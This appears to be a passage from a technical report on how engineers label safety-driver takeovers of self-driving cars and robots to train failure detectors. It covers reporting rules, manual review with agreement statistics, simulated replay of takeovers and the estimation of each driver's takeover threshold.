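Takeover records should have separate fields for the reason and the outcome. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robotics, gives the example of a gripper that closes without securing a cup. The record of the missed grasp shows what happened but not why, since the robot may have misjudged the cup's position, chosen a poor grip or moved too late. A near miss in traffic can also have several possible causes.

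Companies should keep records of precautionary takeovers, even if regulators no longer want them. In the *Final Statement of Reasons* for its new testing rules, the California DMV explains that it dropped disengagement reports because they included precautionary and routine takeovers and gave little insight into safety. It now asks only about takeovers that follow a malfunction or degradation of the system. Developers of failure detectors still need the precautionary takeovers, because they show each driver's threshold for taking over.

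### Takeovers triggered by a machine

The fixed takeover conditions in *Learning from Mistakes*, which takes place entirely in simulation, are as follows:

- **Following:** the expert would slow down behind another vehicle, but the driving model has not responded for half a second.
- **Collision:** a crash will occur within one second if everyone keeps their current velocity.
- **Restarting:** the car is stuck in dense traffic after missing chances to change lanes.

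The expert is also a program, with access to the simulator's full information about the scene. The researchers chose it over a human partly for its consistency. The training data cover the second before each takeover and the two and a half seconds after it, and the log records which condition triggered the takeover. Identical scenes always get identical labels, so σ is zero and there is only one θ.

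That threshold may still be wrong. At 45 mph, the Tempe car travelled 20 metres in one second but needed about 22 metres to stop under maximum braking, so the collision condition would have triggered too late for braking alone to prevent the crash. That condition also assumes constant velocity, so it would miss a child at the kerb who is about to run into the road. A car that ran a red light at an empty junction would probably trigger none of the three conditions.

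On a real road, the rule would also depend on the car's perception. Uber's software detected the Tempe pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact but kept reclassifying the pedestrian as a vehicle, a bicycle or other. With each change it discarded its record of the pedestrian's earlier movements, so it could not predict the pedestrian's path across the road. A collision rule using those predictions would have failed too, although a person watching the road could have seen the pedestrian.

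A rule that uses separate sensors can still help. Uber's modified Volvo came with automatic emergency braking, which Uber's system switched off when it was driving the car. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. Its system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and braked at 1.4 seconds, avoiding the collision in 17 variations and reducing the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

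A trigger can also learn from the people who respond to it. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TimelyDAgger*, developed such a trigger for robot arms. It measures how far the signals inside the robot's neural network depart from those seen in successful demonstrations. When this distance exceeds a threshold γ, an expert takes over and finishes the task. The method then compares the expert's first few actions with the robot's:

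- If the expert begins by reversing the robot's last movement, the takeover probably came too late, and y = 1.
- If there is no reversal and the robot would have done much the same as the expert, the takeover probably came too early, and y = −1.
- Otherwise, y = 0.

The new threshold is γ exp(−βy), where β sets the step size. With β = 0.1, a late takeover lowers the threshold by about 10% and an early one raises it by about 11%, so one of each cancels out. The threshold therefore tends to settle where late and early takeovers are equally common. In most of the settings tested, robots trained on the resulting demonstrations succeeded more often than robots trained with the alternatives on the same amount of expert data.

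Treating late and early takeovers as equally bad makes sense for collecting demonstrations from a robot arm, but not for a car in traffic. A car's trigger should respond more strongly to late takeovers than to early ones, and engineers should raise its threshold only after reviewing the recordings. TimelyDAgger also learns only from completed takeovers, so if the threshold rises so high that failures no longer trigger a takeover, nothing lowers it again. The trigger detects unfamiliar signals, so it can miss a mistake the robot makes in a situation that resembles its successful demonstrations.

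Safety drivers should remain free to take over at any time, whether or not the machine's rule has triggered. If the log records both takeovers and triggers, engineers can review the scenes where only one occurred. Scenes where only the driver acted may contain dangers the rule doesn't cover, and scenes where only the rule triggered may be ones where the driver should have taken over.

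## Deciding which takeovers count as failures and when each failure began

Even with a complete log, engineers still have to decide which takeovers to label as failures and where in each recording the failure began. Either decision can put wrong labels into the training data, no matter how consistently the drivers take over.

### What California now counts as a failure

California also had to decide what counts as a failure when it rewrote its testing rules in 2026 and replaced disengagement reports with reports of system failures. The California DMV defines a system failure as a malfunction that prevents the automated system from reliably doing its part of the driving, including one that only degrades the system's performance.

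The California DMV made the change after companies commented that disengagements are less closely connected with safety than system failures are. The department described the old reports as covering any deactivation, but the old section of the California Code of Regulations required a report only if the technology had failed or if safe operation required the test driver to take control immediately. Companies judged for themselves when safety required a takeover.

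*Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems (ADS)* (Khan, LeMaster and Najm, 2024) found that companies had applied the rule in different ways. The study, written for the US Department of Transportation, covers 14,778 reports from 2022 and 2023. Drivers started 86% of the disengagements, often because their instructions were to disengage if in any doubt. Waymo, by contrast, simulated what would have happened without each takeover and left out the harmless cases. Under the new rules, companies must report system failures whatever a simulation predicts.

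The old reports also give too little detail about what went wrong for engineers to select training examples from them. They contain only 542 distinct descriptions, each used 27 times on average. Apple filed 73% of the reports in 2022 and 49% in 2023. Khan and colleagues sorted the causes by hand, and the share they attributed to planning fell from 30% to 9% in a year. Software updates may account for some of that drop, but companies also joined, left and changed how they described events. An earlier study that Khan and colleagues review had to discard about 147,000 reports from two companies that described every human-started disengagement as "operator takeover".

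The new rules came into force in stages. The California DMV announced their adoption on April 28, 2026, in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Companies must start reporting system failures 120 days after the regulations take effect. If the regulations took effect on April 28, the duty began on August 26, 2026.

California's new definition may be too narrow for training a detector. Khan and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 2,500 disengagements from 2021, which attributed 69% to insufficiencies, such as missing an object or predicting the wrong path for it, and only 14% to faults in software, hardware or other parts of the system. A failure detector most needs examples of these insufficiencies. But a car that misjudges a cyclist's path may have no faulty part, so a company that read "malfunction" strictly might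 not report the takeover, although the definition's phrase about degraded performance could cover it.

### Removing planned manoeuvres

Engineers can use recordings to select takeovers by what happened on the road. Wang and Zhou did this for ADAS-TO, the dataset of 16,446 takeovers described earlier. In about two-thirds of the clips, the carmaker's own system was driving and openpilot only recorded. Each clip runs from ten seconds before the disengagement to ten seconds after it.

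Automatic rules first flagged likely manoeuvres from the steering, turn signals, speed and curvature of the path. Reviewers then watched the full video alongside the recorded signals and applied these criteria:

| Group | What the reviewer had to see | Clips |
|---|---|---|
| Continued driving | The car keeps its lane or follows a vehicle, with no separate manoeuvre and no unclear context | 6,329 |
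| Turning | A turn at an intersection or a departure from the through road | 4,192 |
| Stopping for traffic control | Clear slowing towards a red light, stop sign or stop line | 3,090 |
| Changing lanes | The car crosses a lane line, merges or leaves a merging road | 2,581 |
| Atypical | An unusual scene, faulty data or too little evidence | 254 |

Wang and Zhou selected their final 6,206 takeovers from the first group. A turn signal alone did not count as a lane change. Reviewers kept gentle bends, small steering corrections, and driving slowly or stopping behind another vehicle. They removed roundabouts, speed humps and places where roadworks shifted the lane.

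These criteria suit driver assistance, which in most cars is not designed to turn at junctions or stop at red lights, but a self-driving car under test is supposed to do both. If its safety driver brakes because the car is about to run a red light, anyone applying the ADAS-TO criteria would file the clip under "stopping for traffic control" and discard a serious failure. Engineers with safety-driver data should instead ask whether the driver wanted something the system had not been told to do, such as ending the test or leaving the planned route. The planned path and the crew's stated reason would help answer that.

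Careful reviewers still disagree on some labels. In a blind check of 325 clips, a second round of labelling matched the first 79.4% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.53. By those figures, about 56% of labels would have matched by chance, so the reviewers achieved roughly half of the possible improvement over chance. Wang and Zhou's team did the relabelling without recording who reviewed which clips, so some people may have checked their own earlier labels. Two independent reviewers might agree less often.

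Not all the remaining clips show failures, since a driver may have taken over out of impatience or habit even when no planned manoeuvre is obvious. To find the more serious takeovers, Wang and Zhou searched those above walking pace for warning signs such as a time-to-collision below two seconds, deceleration above 5 m/s² or a large drift within the lane. They reviewed 749 of the flagged cases. In 43% the car was closing rapidly on a vehicle ahead, and in 11% another vehicle had suddenly cut in.

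Most of these signs come from the seconds after the disengagement, so they partly reflect how the human drove. Several cut-offs are set to flag the most extreme 2% of takeovers, so the number flagged doesn't measure how often driver assistance fails.

The video sometimes shows a failure that does not appear in the other signals. In 97 of the 323 rapid-closing cases, the vehicle ahead was plainly visible on camera but was missing from the recorded data on surrounding traffic, or appeared there late or inconsistently. A detector that used only that data would have little chance of learning why the driver braked.

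### The driver's first action

After choosing a takeover, engineers need a fixed point from which to time it. The log records the moment of disengagement, but in about two-thirds of the ADAS-TO takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver had already begun to act. The lead was usually short, with a median of 0.08 seconds across all the braking and steering takeovers, including those where the driver acted at or after disengagement.

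Wang and Zhou counted steering only when the driver pressed on the wheel and it turned faster than 2 degrees per second. They left out the accelerator because pressing it switches off some systems and only overrides others. Drivers can also cancel with a button, which doesn't register as pedal or steering input. In a closer analysis of 308 disengagements, 12 had no recorded driver input from ten seconds before the disengagement to two seconds after it. In another 54, the only input came more than two seconds before the disengagement and may have been unrelated to the takeover.

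The 0.08 seconds mostly reflect how quickly a car switches its assistance off once someone touches the brake or wheel. They don't include the time the driver needed to notice the problem, decide to act and move a foot to the pedal. If the vehicle ahead brakes and the driver presses the pedal two seconds later, the log may show a lead of 0.08 seconds even though the failure began when the vehicle ahead braked.

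No single figure for that human delay fits every takeover. In the Californian studies reviewed earlier, test drivers took under a second on average to respond to an alert, but a safety driver often has to spot the problem without an alert. Wang and Zhou cite work by Eriksson and Stanton in which people took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control in non-critical situations, but they too were responding to a request, and many had no reason to hurry.

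Engineers could try to date the failure from the traffic instead of the driver. For their model of disengagement, Wang and Zhou started each episode when the car had been closing on the vehicle ahead at 0.5 m/s or more for one second. This starting point does not depend on anyone's reactions, but they could not observe it in 666 of 2,288 cases. Closing on slower traffic is also a normal part of driving, so the starting point only marks a situation that may need a response. The system fails only if it responds too late or too weakly.

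### A recipe from a sandwich-making robot

Sa and colleagues allowed for human delay in the labels for ValueFormer, their detector for the sandwich-making robot. The robot's station records a flag for as long as the operator is in control. ValueFormer reads the last eight seconds of camera images and joint positions and estimates whether the robot is making a mistake now. It also produces a second score, called the value, which rises as the robot approaches a finished sandwich and falls when it gets into trouble.

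During training, each score has a loss, a penalty for differing from its label. Sa and colleagues turn each takeover into labels as follows:

1. They find the start and end of the takeover from the flag.
2. They start the "mistake" label 1.5 seconds before the takeover, because the operator reacts late, and end it three seconds after the takeover starts.
3. They leave the span from 5 to 1.5 seconds before the takeover out of the loss for the mistake score. The robot may or may not have begun to fail by then, so the detector pays no penalty for either answer.
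4. They lower the target for the value gradually over that same span, to a fifth of its normal level. It stays there until halfway through the takeover and then climbs back to normal by the time the operator lets go.
5. They halve the weight of the value loss from 1.5 seconds before the takeover until its end, since most of the movements in that period are the human's.

Only 20% of the training frames use these labels. The rest come from recordings in which people marked the mistakes by hand. Sa and colleagues also use only hand-marked recordings for validation, the checks that guide choices during training. This limits the damage if the 1.5-second allowance is wrong.

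Adding the takeover labels raised AUROC and improved the other measures. At the alarm levels used, both detectors in the comparison produced false positives in 5% of frames.

| | Hand-marked labels only | With takeover labels added |
|---|---|---|
| Average precision | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| Takeovers with an alarm beforehand | 35% | 95% |
| Median time from alarm to takeover | 1.2 s | 2.4 s |

All 48 versions with takeover labels had higher average precision than all six without them. Some of the 48 used an allowance of two seconds instead of 1.5, so the result does not depend on that exact figure. Sa and colleagues did not report a version with no allowance, so the improvement may come more from the additional recordings than from the timing of the labels.

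The test also measured alarm timing relative to the operator's takeover, so an alarm 2.4 seconds before a slow operator's takeover may still come well after the mistake. Sa and colleagues acknowledge that their predictions lag the true failure by several seconds. If that holds for these takeovers, many of the mistakes began much more than 1.5 seconds before the operator stepped in.

They also used the scores to choose and weight data for training the robot itself. The robot completed 17 of 20 sandwiches with either of two weighting methods, compared with 14 of 20 when they used only the takeover flags. A difference that small could easily be due to chance.

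### One takeover under two sets of labels

To see how these choices affect the labels, suppose a self-driving car is following another vehicle at 50 km/h. The vehicle ahead brakes, and the automated system does not respond. The safety driver presses the brake 2.5 seconds later and returns control to the system after six seconds. The table compares a fixed ten-second window, like the one Kuhn used at BMW, with the labels that ValueFormer's method would give. Times count from the driver's first action. The logged disengagement comes a few hundredths of a second later, which makes no difference here.

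| Time | On the road | Fixed window | ValueFormer's mistake label |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 to −5 s | Normal following | Failure | No failure |
| −5 to −2.5 s | Normal following | Failure | Left out |
| −2.5 to −1.5 s | Vehicle ahead brakes, system does not respond | Failure | Left out |
| −1.5 to 0 s | Gap closes, driver reacts | Failure | Failure |
| 0 to 3 s | Driver brakes | Not used | Failure |
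| 3 to 6 s | Driver keeps a safe gap | Not used | No failure |

The fixed window covers the whole failure, but three-quarters of the window is normal driving. ValueFormer's recipe labels none of the normal driving before the takeover as failure, but it misses the first second of the failure.

In a car, the recipe also labels three seconds of human braking as failure. Extending the label past the takeover makes sense for the robot, because a dropped slice of cheese is still in the wrong place after the operator takes over. In a car, it could train the detector to recognise the driver's braking, as happened with BATON, so the failure label should end at the driver's first action.

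### What a wrong window teaches

Suppose engineers collect 100 takeovers like this one. A fixed ten-second window gives them 1,000 seconds labelled "failure", and they add 1,000 seconds of undisturbed driving for balance. The data now contain 1,750 seconds of normal driving, 750 of which are wrongly labelled "failure". If normal driving looks the same in both classes, the detector's best-fitting score for it is 750 / 1,750, or 0.43, while real failures score 1. An alarm threshold of 0.5 would still separate the two, but if engineers lowered it to 0.4 to catch more failures, the alarm would sound throughout normal driving.

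In real data, a long window also makes the detector more likely to give busy streets a high score before anything has gone wrong. This may have affected the BMW detectors.

A ten-second window is correct if the label means "someone will take over within ten seconds". A detector trained on that label makes a forecast, which can be useful if the scene contains early signs of trouble, such as a lane closing ahead. In the example, there were no such signs until the vehicle ahead braked, so the detector could learn nothing about this failure from the first 7.5 seconds. Before choosing the window, engineers should decide whether they want a forecast or a judgement about the present, and they should interpret the score accordingly.

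A window that is too short causes the opposite error, labelling failures as safe driving. If engineers labelled only the last second before the driver acted as failure and everything earlier as safe, the detector would learn that a car failing to respond to braking traffic is safe for the first 1.5 seconds. It would then warn the driver only about 14 metres before an attentive driver would have acted anyway.

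Leaving the doubtful seconds out of training avoids both errors. ValueFormer's median alarm came 2.4 seconds before the takeover, within the span that its training leaves out. If Sa and colleagues had labelled that span "no mistake", they would have trained the detector to suppress some of its earliest warnings.

### Choosing the allowance for cars

Before applying the robot's 1.5 seconds to a car, engineers should measure the delay between a fault and the driver's first action, which they can do with the staged faults used in driver training. Suppose that most drivers first brake or steer between one and three seconds after a staged fault. Engineers could then label the last second before the first action as failure, leave out the two seconds before that, and treat earlier driving as normal. Drivers on a closed course expect something to go wrong, so the delay will often be longer on the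 road, and the span left out should be wider.

Differences between drivers also shift the labeled start of a failure. Suppose a scene's risk rises by one point per second on the ten-point scale used earlier, and a takeover becomes necessary at 5. A cautious driver decides to act at 3 and a tolerant driver at 7, and each needs one second to reach the brake. The cautious driver then brakes at 4, one second before a takeover is necessary, and the tolerant driver brakes at 8, three seconds after it became necessary.

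If engineers start each failure label 1.5 seconds before the driver's first action, the cautious driver's label begins 2.5 seconds too early and the tolerant driver's begins 1.5 seconds too late. The two labels for the same event on the same road therefore start four seconds apart. Changing the 1.5-second allowance would shift both labels equally and leave that gap unchanged.

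## Checking takeovers afterwards by review and replay

Even a well-placed label window may mark a failure that never happened. To check a takeover afterwards, engineers can estimate what would have happened without it, either by asking people to judge the recording or by replay, which means continuing the scene in a simulator as if the driver had not acted.

### A review procedure

Reviewers should judge what the car was about to do, not whether they would have taken over themselves. A written severity scale helps with this:

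| Rating | Most likely result within five seconds if nobody had acted |
|---|---|
| 0 | Normal driving |
| 1 | Clumsy or uncomfortable driving, but no conflict with anyone |
| 2 | A conflict that ordinary braking or steering would resolve |
| 3 | A near miss, avoided only by hard braking or swerving |
| 4 | Contact with a person, vehicle or object |

Before the review begins, the company decides which rating makes a takeover necessary, for example 3. r\*, the level of risk that calls for a takeover, is then the same for every driver. A car about to run a red light at an empty junction might score only 1, so the form also needs a box for breaches of traffic law.

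Each clip should stop just before the driver's first action, because reviewers who see the car brake sharply know that the driver thought the scene was dangerous. They will also know this if every clip comes from a takeover, so engineers should mix in clips of uninterrupted driving from similar places. These clips also help engineers check the ratings. If reviewers often give a 4 to scenes that the car drove through without trouble, their ratings of takeovers are probably too high as well.

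Stopping the clip early also hides useful evidence, such as a pedestrian who turned back a second later. So reviewers can then watch the rest and give a second rating, which engineers store separately because seeing the driver's reaction may have influenced it.

At least three people should rate each clip independently, and they should see some clips twice to test their consistency. The median rating can then determine the label. If the ratings differ widely, such as 1, 3 and 4, engineers might leave the takeover out of training or give it less weight. But reviewers have thresholds too, so the median reflects the middle reviewer's threshold, just as a detector trained on pooled takeovers reflects the middle driver's.

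### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

Suppose two reviewers judge the same 100 takeovers, and each decides that ten were needed:

| | B: needed | B: not needed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: needed | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| A: not needed | 6 | 84 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

They agree on 88 of the 100, which sounds good. But two people who each picked ten takeovers at random would agree on about 82, because they would both reject most of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

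κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82, so κ = (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.33. If each reviewer had marked half the takeovers as needed and they had still agreed on 88, kappa would have been 0.76. When real failures are rare, engineers should also check how often reviewers agree on which takeovers were needed. In the first case, at least one reviewer marked 16 takeovers as needed, but both marked only four of them.

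Kappa can also be low because reviewers have different thresholds. Suppose B marks 30 takeovers as needed, including all ten that A marked. They agree on 80, and kappa is 0.41, although they may rank the scenes by danger in the same order. Clearer wording on the scale could fix that, but it would help less with the reviewers in the table, who mostly picked different takeovers. A high kappa does not show that the labels are right, since two reviewers trained by the same company may share the same tolerance for risk.

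For comparison, the people who sorted the ADAS-TO clips by manoeuvre had a kappa of 0.53. Agreement on whether a takeover was needed could well be lower, because a turn or lane change is visible on video, while the need for a takeover depends on what would have happened without it.

### The Vay study

Hans and Adamy (2025), in *Learning from Disengagements*, reviewed video of interventions at Vay, a company whose remote drivers control cars over a wireless connection. In Las Vegas, 25 remote drivers covered 14,292 km with a safety driver in the car, who was therefore supervising a human rather than driving software. The remote drivers announced what they were about to do, and the safety driver took over if they did something else, broke a traffic rule or created a potentially unsafe situation.

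Hans and Adamy sorted 183 interventions by the remote driver's error:

| Error | Interventions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Impatient with, or slow to react to, other road users or obstacles | 69 | 38% |
| Leaving the lane | 41 | 22% |
| Braking too late for a stop sign or traffic light | 35 | 19% |
| Misjudging a light that was turning red | 14 | 8% |
| Other | 24 | 13% |

They had already excluded interventions caused by technical faults or by other people's bad driving, and kept only those in which they considered the safety driver's action appropriate. They still could not tell whether the interventions had been necessary. The video might show a remote driver braking too late for a stop sign, but not whether the car would have stopped a metre past the line or hit someone without the intervention.

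Some classifications also relied on the safety driver's opinion. In the most common type of red-light case, the remote driver reacted, but the safety driver thought the decision was wrong and took over. A cautious safety driver would have produced more of these cases.

Interventions became much rarer over each remote driver's first 400 km, which Hans and Adamy attribute to learning. The safety drivers may also have grown more tolerant of people they had come to trust. If reviewers had rated severity without knowing how experienced each remote driver was, their ratings could have helped separate the two explanations.

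### How replay continues the scene

Replay can test what the video leaves open. Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, describe how Waymo does it:

1. They give the simulator the car's position, orientation, speed and acceleration just before the takeover, along with its recorded sensor data. The simulator runs the driving software that was in the car at the time and continues for a few seconds.
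2. They check whether the simulated car ever overlaps with the recorded position of another road user.
3. If it does, they replace that road user's recorded movements with a model of how a person would try to avoid the collision, given realistic limits on response time, braking and steering.
4. If the two still touch, they estimate the severity from the object struck, the speed and the angle.

The third step is necessary because other people were reacting to the safety driver. In an example from Schwall and colleagues, the car slows for a pedestrian near a crosswalk. The safety driver sees that the pedestrian is not going to cross, takes over and speeds up again, so the car behind has no reason to brake. In the simulation, the automated car keeps slowing and the recorded car behind would drive into it, although a real driver would probably have braked.

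Waymo used the behaviour models only where the second step found an overlap, so it could have missed some collisions. For example, if a cyclist stopped because the safety driver sounded the horn, the recorded cyclist also stops in the simulation, even though nobody sounds a horn there. No overlap appears, and the takeover looks unnecessary.

Whether a replay ends in a collision can depend on the response time assumed for other drivers. Suppose an automated car travelling at 50 km/h brakes hard for a shadow, and the safety driver takes over to cancel the braking. Another car is following 20 metres behind at the same speed. In the replay without the takeover, the automated car brakes to a stop and the follower brakes equally hard after a delay. Each second of delay uses up about 14 metres of the gap, so the cars touch if the delay exceeds 1.44 seconds. With a fixed response time of 1.2 seconds,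 there is no contact. If response times instead follow a normal distribution with a mean of 1.2 seconds and a standard deviation of 0.3 seconds, 21% of runs end in contact.

Waymo's published results came from models that always give the same response to the same input. Schwall and colleagues chose these models for simplicity and suggested probabilistic ones as a possible improvement. Probabilities also make better labels, because a one-in-five chance of a crash justifies a takeover even if the most likely outcome is harmless. Engineers can run each replay many times, weight the contacts and near misses by severity, and compare the result with r\*.

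### Simulated contacts at Google and Waymo

Google's self-driving project, which became Waymo in December 2016, used replay starting with its first disengagement report to the California DMV. That report covered 424,331 miles up to November 2015. It listed 69 takeovers that were needed for safe operation, and the project concluded from replay that 13 of them would have ended in contact if the driver had not acted.

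The following year, Waymo (2016) described replaying each incident with thousands of slight variations in the timing, speed and angle of road users' movements. The rate of reportable takeovers by drivers had fallen from 0.16 to 0.13 per 1,000 miles. The main text no longer reported the number of simulated contacts, so readers could not tell whether the remaining takeovers had become more or less serious.

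Schwall and colleagues published the next detailed count, covering 6.1 million miles that Waymo's cars drove with trained operators around Phoenix in 2019. When the disengagements were replayed without the takeover, 27 ended in contact. In two more cases, a real contact happened after the operator took over, and the contact in replay was moderately worse. Of these 29 simulated contacts, 16 were too minor for any expected injury, and five were severe enough to set off an airbag.

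More than 99.9% of the disengagements led to no simulated contact. With 27 contacts, that implies at least 27,000 disengagements. The count includes every switch out of automated mode, and only a tiny fraction of those had anything to do with safety, so the figure doesn't show that 99.9% of safety takeovers were unnecessary. Google's first report had already left out routine disengagements, and 19% of the drivers' takeovers in it would have ended in contact if the driver hadn't intervened. The results differ mostly because the two analyses counted different sets of disengagements.

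Even after a replay, someone may have to decide what another driver would have done. In one of the Phoenix cases, a car was coming the wrong way down the Waymo car's lane at night. In the simulation, the Waymo car braked to a stop and the other car hit it at 29 mph. The simulation assumed that the other driver would not react, because Waymo's analysts judged from the driving that the person was badly impaired or fatigued. The takeover was probably needed, but the automated car had done little wrong. Engineers should therefore label this case "failure" if they want the detector to warn of danger, but not if they want it to find faults in the software.

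Simulated contacts alone would also give a detector very few examples to learn from. Waymo found 27 in a year of testing, whereas Kuhn trained on more than 2,000 disengagements. Waymo looks for near misses in its replays as well, and a training set would need to include those.

Schwall and colleagues caution that some simulated collisions might not have happened in reality, and that some events that were harmless in replay might have ended in a collision, for example if the other driver had been distracted. Waymo's behaviour models are proprietary, so outsiders cannot check how often either error occurs. The method's main strength is that it simulates only the moments after a takeover. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) rates its credibility as very high because the real software drives the real car up to that point.

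### Simulators that learn from recordings

*DRARL* describes a dilemma for engineers without Waymo's behaviour models. If other road users repeat their recorded movements in the replay, they cannot react to the automated car. If a model moves them instead, they may never do what made the driver take over.

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested the first option in *ReactSim-Bench*, using 2,636 scenes in which the automated car leaves its recorded path and other road users have to respond. When the other road users repeated their recorded movements instead, the car collided with at least one of them in 83% of scenes. The researchers selected scenes that would force a reaction, so the share should be much lower for ordinary takeovers. They also point out that the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, a popular test of traffic simulators, lets the simulator move the automated car as well as everyone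 else. The simulator can then coordinate them all to avoid a crash, which it could not do in a replay where the driving software controls the car.

Newer simulators, called world models, are neural networks that generate how a scene continues, often as camera images. Waymo (2026) introduced one that produces both camera and lidar data and can rerun a recorded drive along a different route. The company suggests using it to check whether its car could safely have driven on instead of yielding, which is similar to what reviewers need to know about a takeover. The announcement included no accuracy figures.

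*Sim2Val* (2025) compared simulation with real driving by replaying two seconds of each recorded road-test event, such as an intersection, curve or stop, and simulating the next eight. Measures such as the distance to the nearest road user at the end of the simulation correlated highly with the real values. This is encouraging for simulations of ordinary driving, but weaker evidence for simulations of emergencies.

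Takeovers can cause a learned simulator to predict too few collisions. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) explains that safety drivers resolve most conflicts before they become collisions, so nearly every dangerous scene in the training data ends safely. When the researchers gave two existing models, Vista and GEM, dashcam footage from shortly before real crashes, the models often generated a future with no collision. An engineer who used such a simulator for replay would wrongly label many justified takeovers as precautionary and would have no obvious reason to doubt the result.

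The researchers then trained their own model on routine driving plus 6,194 clips of real crashes. They tested it on 100 crashes, starting between 2 and 0.5 seconds before impact, and it predicted the collisions more faithfully than the existing models. Training on so many crashes might make a model predict collisions where there are none, so they also tested it on 150 clips without a collision. The rate of false collisions stayed relatively low.

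Engineers can run a similar check before using any simulator to label takeovers. They can start it a few seconds before crashes, near misses and uneventful moments in which nobody took over, and compare the simulated outcomes with the real ones. If the simulator reproduces only 60 of every 100 real collisions and does equally badly on takeovers, it will label as unnecessary about 40 of every 100 takeovers that prevented a collision.

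### Sampling ordinary driving for missed takeovers

Reviewing or replaying every takeover doesn't reveal cases where the safety driver should have taken over but didn't, because a missed takeover leaves no disengagement in the log. Engineers have to look for missed takeovers in driving that nobody interrupted. Replaying that driving with small variations can show whether the car got through by luck.

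Random sampling is a slow way to find missed failures. In the log of the three imaginary drivers, 29,042 scenes had no takeover, and 165 of those were failures that the tolerant driver had missed. Reviewers who watched 1,000 of these scenes, chosen at random, would expect to find about six of the failures.

Reviewers would find more of the dangers that drivers missed by concentrating on suspicious scenes, such as those with a small gap, hard braking by another vehicle or a press of the discomfort button. Software can help select these scenes. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes "Critic" models that search driving logs for interesting or problematic scenes. A model trained only on takeovers would be less suitable because it would tend to miss the same dangers as the drivers.

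Reviewers also need a random sample of the scenes that the search did not flag, or they cannot tell how much it missed. Suppose it flags 1,000 scenes from the three-driver log, and reviewers watch 500 from each group:

| | Scenes | Missed takeovers | Scenes reviewed | Expected number found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,000 | 120 | 500 | 60 |
| Not flagged | 28,042 | 45 | 500 | 0.8 |

Each missed takeover that reviewers find in the flagged scenes represents two, and each one they find in the unflagged scenes represents 56. If they find 60 in the flagged scenes and one in the unflagged scenes, they estimate 176 missed takeovers, close to the true 165. But finding one more or one fewer in the unflagged scenes would change the estimate by 56. Even if they found none there, the 95% upper limit on missed takeovers in that group would be about 0.6% of its scenes, or nearly 170.

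## Estimating each driver's threshold during training

Review and replay can correct some labels, but a fleet records far more driving than anyone can check, so most labels will still depend on one driver's decision. If the log identifies the driver, engineers can estimate each driver's threshold for taking over while they train the detector. The detector can then learn how risky a scene is separately from how cautious the driver was.

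### One extra number per driver

The model gives the chance that driver d takes over in scene x as

logit P(takeover | x, d) = β(f(x) − θ_d)

The logit of a probability p is its log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). Here f(x) is the detector's score for the scene, θ_d is the driver's takeover threshold, and β controls how steeply the chance of a takeover rises around that threshold. The curve is almost the same as in the earlier threshold model, with f(x) in place of R and β ≈ 1.7/σ.

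A neural network calculates f(x) from the recording, and each driver has a single threshold, θ_d. If P is the predicted probability of a takeover, the penalty for each scene is −ln P if the driver took over and −ln(1 − P) if not. Training adjusts the network and the thresholds together to minimize the total penalty. If a driver takes over more often than the model predicts, training lowers that driver's θ_d. At the best fit, the predicted number of takeovers equals the actual number for every driver. Engineers then use f as the detector, without the thresholds.

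Subtracting a single number for each driver forces all drivers to share one ranking of scenes. If engineers instead gave the network the driver's identity as an ordinary input, it could learn a different ranking for each driver, and nobody would know which driver to enter once the detector was in use.

If engineers balance takeovers and non-takeovers separately for each driver, every driver takes over in half of the remaining scenes, and most of the evidence about thresholds is lost. Discarding non-takeovers at the same rate for every driver shifts all the estimated thresholds equally, which preserves the differences between drivers.

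### When takeover rates reveal the thresholds

In the three-driver example, the takeover rates alone are enough. All three drivers meet the same mix of scenes, risk follows a standard normal distribution, and the drivers perceive it perfectly. A driver who takes over in 6.68% of scenes must therefore have a threshold that 93.32% of scenes fall below:

θ = Φ⁻¹(1 − takeover rate) = Φ⁻¹(0.9332) = 1.5

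The same calculation gives a threshold of 2.0 for the driver with 228 takeovers in 10,000 scenes and 2.5 for the one with 62. If engineers did not know the distribution of risk, they would learn only the order of the thresholds and the share of scenes above each one.

The calculation fails if the drivers work on different routes. Three drivers with identical thresholds would produce the same counts if one route were riskier than average and another safer:

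| Takeovers per 10,000 scenes | Explanation 1: same scenes | Explanation 2: different routes |
|---|---|---|
| 668 | θ = 1.5 | Average risk 0.5, θ = 2 |
| 228 | θ = 2.0 | Average risk 0, θ = 2 |
| 62 | θ = 2.5 | Average risk −0.5, θ = 2 |

Training f and θ together does not solve this by itself. Suppose one driver works all the night shifts and no day shifts. Adding 0.5 to f for every night scene and 0.5 to that driver's θ changes none of the predictions, so the data fit both versions equally well. The drivers have to share some scenes, or encounter scenes similar enough for the detector to score them alike. If the night driver also works some day shifts, the same θ has to fit both the day and night shifts.

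Examiners in oral and practical tests present the same problem, because a low mark can mean a weak candidate or a strict examiner. *Assessment of examiner leniency and stringency ('hawk-dove effect')* analysed 142,030 marks from a British clinical examination for doctors. The researchers could compare examiners who had never marked the same candidates if a chain of shared candidates and colleagues linked them. The full data formed one connected network, as did each of the three sets of three sittings they tried. But one pair of sittings split into 19 separate groups, and the strictness of examiners in different groups could not be compared.

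A fleet can check its schedule the same way before training by linking any two drivers who have covered the same route at similar hours. One link is enough in principle to connect two groups, but it gives a poor estimate. Uto (2020) notes in *Accuracy of performance-test linking based on a many-facet Rasch model* that the accuracy of such comparisons depends heavily on how many raters and tasks the tests share.

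### Fixing the scale

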